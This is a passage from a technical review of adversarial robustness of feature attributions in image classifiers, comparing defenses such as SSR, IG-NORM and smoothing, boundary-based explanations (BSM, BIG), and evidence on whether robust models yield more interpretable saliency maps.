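Wang and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from ImageNet and 500 from CIFAR-10, allowing pixel changes of up to 2, 4, 8 and 16 on a scale of 255. They measured the cosine distance between the explanations before and after each attack, which is 0 if the two point in the same direction and 1 if they are perpendicular, and reported the area under the resulting curve. The curve is 3 units wide, so a score of .93 means an average distance of .31.

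They compared SSR with adversarial training and with IG-NORM, which penalizes differences between the Integrated Gradients maps of an image and its altered copy. The table gives the scores under the top-k attack, and lower scores are better. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Data and training | Saliency map | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Uniform Gradient | Hours per epoch | Training accuracy |
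|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | .93 | .76 | .49 | .41 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | .70 | .60 | .62 | .67 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, SSR | .45 | .35 | .35 | .39 | 0.18 | 81.2% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | .55 | .36 | .47 | .49 | 0.24 | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-10, IG-NORM | .12 | .06 | .12 | .08 | 0.44 | 49.5% |

Smoothing roughly halved the distance on ImageNet but helped little on CIFAR-10, where Integrated Gradients did best. Under Dombrowski and colleagues' attack, however, Uniform Gradient did best on CIFAR-10, at .54. A NeurIPS reviewer of Wang and colleagues' paper objected that the results had no measure of variability, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

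SSR reduced the distance by about 40%. IG-NORM was far more robust, but it took more than twice as long per epoch, and the resulting network misclassified half of its training images. Wang and colleagues also found IG-NORM sensitive to the initial weights. Another reviewer still considered SSR "way weaker" than IG-NORM and not much faster.

The comparison with adversarial training favors SSR because the altered training images could differ from the originals by a total distance of only 0.25 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. According to the supplement, adversarial training made attributions much more robust when pixels were scaled from 0 to 1, where 0.25 is a change 255 times as large. In a separate test on ImageNet, an adversarially trained network had a saliency-map score of .31, better than either smoothing method achieved on the ordinary network.

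Wang and colleagues also tested whether an attack on one explanation carries over to others. This matters because a saliency map takes much less computation to attack, since it needs one gradient while the other methods used 50. They altered 200 ImageNet images, targeting only the saliency map, and then computed all four explanations. The mass-center attack carried over to Integrated Gradients much more than to the smoothed maps, with scores of 1.01 for the saliency map, .79 for Integrated Gradients, .47 for SmoothGrad and .41 for Uniform Gradient.

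These numbers also cast doubt on the main experiment, where the attack was probably too weak to show what a determined attacker could do. That attack targeted the smoothed maps directly, and an attack designed for SmoothGrad should damage it more than one designed for another explanation. Yet the scores were almost the same, at .49 and .41, though the two tests used different attacks and different numbers of images.

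### Have smoothing defenses held up?

Wang and Kong (2024) later found smaller benefits from smoothing. In *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, they attacked smoothed maps directly on CIFAR-10 and measured the overlap between the most important pixels before and after the attack. On an ordinary network, smoothing with uniform noise raised the overlap from .34 to .39 for saliency maps and from .47 to .53 for Integrated Gradients. On a network trained with IG-NORM, smoothing lowered the overlap from .66 to .63 and from .71 to .67, respectively.

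Other attacks get around smoothing. Ajalloeian, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2022) found in *On Smoothed Explanations* that smoothed explanations mainly resist additive attacks, which add a small amount to each pixel, and that combining these with other kinds of change could still manipulate them. Smoothing also fails against someone who controls the training. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) describes an experiment that trained networks so that their gradients pointed to an arbitrary patch in the corner of every image. Accuracy stayed the same, but the SmoothGrad maps became uninterpretable too.

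In *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2022) identified a separate weakness in penalizing the Hessian. Readers usually look at the few highest-scoring features, and whether these keep their ranks also depends on the gaps between scores. If two features score 0.51 and 0.50, a tiny change can swap them. In one of their examples, an altered map kept 36% of the original's top 50 pixels, while another kept 92% even though it was farther from the original by ordinary distance. They therefore train the network to widen the gaps as well as to reduce the Hessian.

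Researchers have also looked for certificates, proofs that no change up to a given size can alter the explanation by more than a stated amount. Wang and Kong proved one for maps smoothed with uniform noise. On ImageNet, their best result guaranteed a cosine similarity of at least .30 against changes of total length up to 0.5, which still allows the explanation to turn by as much as 72 degrees.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels instead. They add noise to the image many times and record whether each pixel is among the top K% in each resulting explanation. If a pixel gets the same answer in more than a share τ of all noisy copies, that answer is guaranteed to hold for every change to the image shorter than σΦ⁻¹(τ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal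 distribution function. Otherwise the method gives no answer. With σ = 0.25, the guaranteed distance is 0.17 for τ = 0.75 and 0.58 for τ = 0.99, far below the 3.0 that the weakest attack in the 2020 ImageNet experiments allows. The method works with any explanation technique, and Anani and colleagues tested it on 12, but the guarantee covers only the smoothed yes-or-no map.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) criticize existing certificates because they rely on heavily smoothed classifiers and are often too conservative. They propose a probabilistic guarantee and find that mild smoothing balances accuracy and stability better. Smoothing has become a useful basis for proofs, but the available guarantees are either weak or limited to small changes.

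### A stable explanation can still be wrong

A method that returns the same heat map for every image has λ = 0 but explains nothing. Less extreme failures are harder to notice. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that a very stable map can highlight a misleading region, because training for stability doesn't check whether the model uses the right features.

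Smoothing can also make an explanation less faithful to the model. SmoothGrad accurately describes a blurred version of the model, which may behave differently from the model that made the prediction. A NeurIPS reviewer of Dombrowski and colleagues' 2019 paper raised the same concern about rounding the ReLUs, asking how the result could still explain the original network. *SAM* (2020) gives an example in which averaging over a larger number of noisy copies made a network's SmoothGrad map more similar to the map for a different prediction by a different network. In *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, Tan and Tian (2023) prove that smoothing a non-robust model makes its explanations more robust, but they argue that it also makes them less faithful.

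Measures of stability can also give conflicting results. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made saliency maps more stable under random noise but worsened their relative output stability, the ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the output. On CIFAR-10, this ratio rose from 2.33 to 2.55, where lower is better. Smoothing the network's internal features during training lowered it only to 2.54. The ratio can rise if explanations change more or outputs change less, and adversarial training is meant to make outputs change less.

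An unstable explanation can still be correct. The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) is (1, 0) where x₁ is larger and (0, 1) where x₂ is larger, so it can differ between two neighboring points. If an attacker moves the input from one point to the other, the gradient changes but is still correct. A person reading the gradient goes wrong by assuming that it also holds for all inputs that look the same.

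## Are robust models easier to explain, and why?

Adversarial training affects both how fast gradients change and how they look. An ordinary image classifier's saliency map often looks like static, while a robust classifier's tends to trace the object. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, credit Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues with first reporting this. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues then generated simple images by repeatedly changing an input along a robust classifier's gradient.

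In the 2021 paper, Wang and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They argue that a robust model's gradient is closer to perpendicular to a nearby decision boundary.

### From one flat boundary to many

For a linear classifier, the gradient is always normal to the boundary. The normal is also the direction of the smallest change that alters the prediction, so it shows which features matter most to the decision.

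In a ReLU network, the gradient at an input may be normal to a piece of the decision boundary that isn't the nearest one. Let q(x₁, x₂) = min(x₁, 2x₂) be the "cat" score minus the "dog" score, so that the network predicts "cat" when both features are positive. At the input (1, 0.8), the gradient is (1, 0), which gives x₂ no importance. But the nearest boundary point is (1, 0), which differs from the input only in x₂, and the gradient there is (0, 2).

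Wang and colleagues therefore propose two explanations that use the nearest boundary point x′. The boundary-based saliency map (BSM) is the gradient at x′ instead of at the input. Boundary-based Integrated Gradients (BIG) is Integrated Gradients with x′ as the baseline. BIG collects gradients from every linear region that the line from x′ to the input crosses.

| Method | Scores for x₁ and x₂ at (1, 0.8) |
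|---|---|
| Saliency map | 1 and 0 |
| BSM | 0 and 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 1 and 0 |
| BIG, baseline (1, 0) | 0 and 1 |

Integrated Gradients and BIG both account for the full change of 1 in the output, but they attribute it to different features. BIG assigns x₁ zero because x₁ is the same at the input and at the nearest boundary point. The prediction would also change if x₁ became negative, so the zero means only that x₁ plays no part in the smallest input change that alters the prediction.

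### Black and white baselines

Integrated Gradients multiplies by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so a black pixel always scores zero with a black baseline, even if it belongs to a black dog. White pixels also score zero with a white baseline. In the pictures Wang and colleagues show, the background got more of the attribution when the dog was the same color as the baseline.

BIG avoids this choice because each image has its own baseline. In one test, the network labeled a picture of a black dog and a white dog "Labrador retriever". Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gave weight to the white dog, while BIG mainly highlighted the black one. The prediction changed to "English foxhound" when the researchers removed the black dog, but stayed the same when they removed the white one. This result supports BIG, but it comes from a single picture. Users of BIG also have to choose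 a method for finding the boundary point, and different methods can find different points.

### Do the proofs hold?

The main proposition in the paper concerns a model whose saliency map g has robustness constant λ at least as far as x′. If n is the normal of the boundary at x′, then

‖n − g(x)‖ ≤ λ‖x − x′‖.

The proof takes n to be the gradient of the predicted class's score at x′, and the inequality then follows from the definition of attribution robustness. But the boundary is where two class scores are equal, so the gradient of one score is generally not normal to it. Suppose the scores are 2a + b and b. They are equal where a = 0, so the normal is (1, 0), but the gradient of the first score is (2, 1). Both scores are linear, so the saliency map never changes and λ is zero. The proposition then implies that the saliency map equals the normal, but they are 27 degrees apart.

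Using the difference between the two scores as the quantity of interest fixes the error. Here the difference is 2a, and its gradient, (2, 0), is normal to the boundary.

Even the repaired proposition doesn't show that robust models have better-aligned gradients. For that, robust predictions would have to lead to robust explanations. Wang and colleagues rely partly on their 2020 paper for this claim, but its theorem on the subject is false as stated. Robust training also moves the boundary away from the input, which makes the bound looser. In their ImageNet experiments, the average distance to the boundary rose from 0.55 to 2.62, so λ would have to fall by a factor of almost five to keep the bound the same.

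Wang and colleagues also offer a theorem about one-layer networks smoothed with Gaussian noise. In an earlier version of the paper, they bounded the change in the gradient by a multiple of the distance to the decision boundary. They then replaced that distance with the radius within which the smoothed model is certain to keep its prediction. The boundary can lie farther away than this radius, so the step is valid only if the two are equal.

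The version published at ICML has a different theorem, which avoids this step but says little about direction. If a class score is ReLU(w·x), the gradient of its smoothed version is

Φ(w·x / (σ‖w‖)) w,

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The multiplier Φ varies between 0 and 1, but the gradient always points along w. The theorem therefore limits only how much the gradient's length can change, and can't explain why a gradient would turn toward the normal. For deep networks, the case for the boundary explanation rests on experiments.

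### How well do gradients match the boundary?

Finding the nearest boundary point of a ReLU network exactly is computationally intractable in general, so Wang and colleagues approximate it with three adversarial attacks and keep the closest successful result. The main attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps within a size limit, which they increased across runs. The choice of attacks can change the estimated distance a lot. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, adding a second attack, by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, cut the average from 0.41 to 0.12.

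They then compared the saliency map with BSM for ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet50, a widely used image network. The table also includes the cosine distances from the slides for Wang and colleagues' conference talk. The robust CIFAR-10 network was trained on changes with a total length of up to 0.5, and the robust ImageNet network on changes of up to 3.0.

| Network | Distance between saliency map and BSM | Cosine distance | Average distance to boundary |
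|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 59.96 | .44 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 1.23 | .05 | 1.10 |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 8.48 | .28 | 0.55 |
| ImageNet, robust | 0.41 | .13 | 2.62 |

The fall from 8.48 to 0.41 exaggerates the improvement. Two vectors of length 1 can be at most 2 apart, so the gradients can't have been normalized, and shorter gradients would reduce the distance even if their directions stayed the same. Cosine distance, which ignores length, fell by about half on ImageNet, meaning the angle shrank from about 44 to 30 degrees. On CIFAR-10, the angle shrank from about 56 to 18 degrees. The robust networks' gradients therefore turn less on the way to the boundary, even though the boundary is much farther away.

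These angles are only approximate evidence about the normal. BSM uses the gradient of a single class score, which has the same problem here as in the proposition. In addition, the attacks on ImageNet found a boundary point for only 72% of the images with the ordinary network and 74% with the robust one. For the rest, the program used the point where a failed attack had stopped.

### Do the maps highlight the object?

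Wang and colleagues tested the explanations on 1,500 correctly classified ImageNet images with bounding boxes, rectangles that people had drawn around the object. They used several measures, including these three:

- Localization is the number of pixels in the box with positive scores, divided by the number of pixels that are in the box, have a positive score, or both.
- Energy is the share of the total positive score that falls inside the box.
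- Positive share is the part of the scores inside the box that is positive, weighted by size.

The table also includes Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), a method by Deng Pan and colleagues that averages gradients along the path of an attack instead of a straight line. Each cell gives the score for the ordinary network, then the robust one.

| Method | Localization | Energy | Positive share |
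|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | .33 / .33 | .47 / .60 | .50 / .50 |
| BSM | .33 / .33 | .47 / .60 | .50 / .50 |
| SmoothGrad | .34 / .34 | .55 / .62 | .50 / .51 |
| Integrated Gradients | .34 / .33 | .50 / .65 | .51 / .65 |
| AGI | .33 / .39 | .48 / .64 | .58 / .88 |
| BIG | .38 / .39 | .54 / .74 | .87 / .92 |

BIG did best overall, although SmoothGrad had slightly higher energy on the ordinary network. Many of the other scores are close to chance. If a box covers half the image, random attributions would score .33 on localization and .50 on both energy and positive share. The ordinary network's saliency map has almost exactly these scores.

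Robust training clearly raised energy but barely changed localization for most methods. Localization counts every positive pixel equally, however small its score, so it can stay the same even when the largest scores shift toward the object.

The BSM results are a problem for the boundary explanation. If closeness to the boundary's normal were enough to make a map interpretable, BSM should score well even on an ordinary network, since it comes from the boundary itself. Yet it scored the same as the saliency map on both networks, and robust training improved both methods equally. This suggests that robust training makes the boundary more meaningful, although the failed attacks and the use of a single class score weaken the test. Wang and colleagues conclude that one piece of the boundary provides too little information, so they prefer BIG. But BIG's energy on the ordinary network was .54, well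 below the .65 for Integrated Gradients on the robust one.

They also checked whether images with better-aligned gradients had better maps. On the ordinary network, alignment correlated with localization and energy at between .24 and .46, so it accounts for at most about a fifth of the variation in either. The correlations with positive share and with a fourth measure, concentration, were weak or negative. Alignment again means a small distance between unnormalized vectors, so an image with small gradients counts as well aligned.

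A bounding box is also an imperfect standard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some boxes miss relevant objects and others include too much background. If a network recognizes a boat partly by the water around it, an accurate explanation should highlight the water, but it will lose points for it.

### Other networks and explanation methods

*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) is a much broader comparison, covering 12 image networks and nine explanation methods. Robust networks were significantly better at locating the object with the three gradient-based methods. They were not significantly better with methods that use the activations of the last convolutional layer, such as GradCAM, or with methods that cover parts of the image and measure the effect, such as RISE. GradCAM and RISE gave the best results overall, so a user has little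 reason to train a robust network just to locate objects.

Robust training also made the networks less accurate. ResNet-50 classified 76% of ImageNet images correctly after ordinary training and 56% after adversarial training. Two versions trained on both original and altered images reached 77%, and their localization was between that of the ordinary and robust versions.

Nourelahi and colleagues also ran two tests that don't use bounding boxes. The insertion test starts with a blank image, adds the highest-scoring pixels first, and records the probability of the class as the image fills in. A higher average probability is better. The deletion test removes the highest-scoring pixels first, and a lower average is better. Ordinary networks always did better on insertion and robust ones on deletion.

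This is probably because robust networks are less confident. ResNet-50's average confidence was .89 after ordinary training and .56 after adversarial training. Lower probabilities throughout worsen a network's insertion score and improve its deletion score, whatever the quality of its maps. Across networks, average confidence had a correlation of .88 with the deletion score. These tests therefore can't show whether robust models are easier to explain.

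They are more useful for comparing methods on the same network, and two later papers did this with BIG. In *MFABA*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that BIG did better than Integrated Gradients on insertion for all three networks tested (.29 to .15 on ResNet-50, for example), but worse on deletion for all three. BIG was also about 18 times slower on ImageNet with ResNet-50, because it has to search for the boundary first.

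*Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution over Global Exploration* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) corrected an error in earlier test code, which had ranked the pixels separately in each color channel. BIG still beat Integrated Gradients on insertion for all four networks tested, but the plain saliency map beat BIG on three of them. On Inception-v3, the scores were .31 for the saliency map, .21 for BIG and .11 for Integrated Gradients. Both papers introduce competing methods, so their authors had an interest in the outcome. Even so, BIG's advantage inside bounding boxes doesn't reliably extend to tests of what changes the output.

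### Rival explanations

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that ordinary networks use "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the label but that tiny changes can reverse. Robust training makes these patterns useless, so the network has to rely on features that people can also see. This would explain why the boundary becomes more meaningful, but it may not be the whole explanation. If it were, one might expect every explanation method to find the object more easily in robust networks, but Nourelahi and colleagues saw this only with gradients. The other methods may be too coarse to detect the difference. GradCAM, for instance, often starts from a grid of only 7 × 7 cells.

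Christian Etmann and colleagues, also in 2019, proposed that robust models have gradients that resemble the input. The idea is simplest for a linear classifier with score difference w·x, whose boundary passes through the origin. The distance from x to the boundary is

|w·x| / ‖w‖ = ‖x‖ |cos θ|,

where θ is the angle between the input and the gradient. For an input of fixed length, a larger distance therefore means that the gradient is more closely aligned with the image, apart from its sign. In a deep network, the gradient changes from place to place, so the relation is no longer exact.

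Srinivas and colleagues offer a third explanation, based on the fact that natural images make up a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixels. They model these images as a curved surface, or manifold. A small step along the manifold leads to another natural-looking image, while a step off it adds something like static. They call a model off-manifold robust if its output changes much less under noise off the manifold than under noise in general.

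They prove that, for very small noise, this is equivalent to having a gradient that lies mostly along the manifold. The output changes by approximately the gradient g times the noise, so the average squared change is proportional to ‖g‖². With only off-manifold noise, it is proportional to ‖g_off‖², where g_off is the part of the gradient that points off the manifold. The ratio ‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖² therefore measures both properties. If the gradient has length 3 along the manifold and 1 off it, the ratio is 1/10.

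This equivalence doesn't explain why adversarial training, which makes a model resist changes in every direction, would have a stronger effect off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues argue that a classifier must be sensitive to changes along the manifold to tell natural images apart, but doesn't benefit from sensitivity off it. In their experiments, robust models were off-manifold robust, whether the training used adversarial examples, smoothing or a penalty on the size of the gradient. The more off-manifold robust the models were, the more their gradients resembled those of a model trained to generate images.

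Srinivas and colleagues also prove that the gradients of the best possible classifier follow only the part of the image that carries information about the label, such as a cat but not the sofa behind it. *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient Based Explanations* (2023) had linked meaningful-looking gradients to the manifold of whole images, which includes the sofa. The narrower version fits the bounding-box results better, but it remains a hypothesis for real networks. It also depends on separating the object from the background, which they say is impossible when the background helps predict the class.

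The off-manifold and boundary-based explanations are compatible. The off-manifold explanation could account for why a robust model's boundary normals look like parts of objects, and the smaller turn in the gradient explains why a map computed at the input resembles those normals.

### Beyond image benchmarks

The benefit may be specific to images. According to *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), robust features in other kinds of data don't correspond in the same way to the patterns people perceive, and adversarial training on such data can make explanations less faithful to the model.

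It is also unclear whether sharper maps help people. In a 2026 study, Bhusal and colleagues showed saliency maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The maps came from an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one, and one that combined adversarial training with internal smoothing. Without knowing which network each map came from, the students rated whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it made them trust the classification. Such ratings measure how convincing a map is, and a convincing map does harm if it leads people to trust a wrong prediction. Nourelahi and colleagues consider it more objective to measure whether maps make people faster or more accurate at a task, but they found such a study too expensive to run for every combination of network and method.
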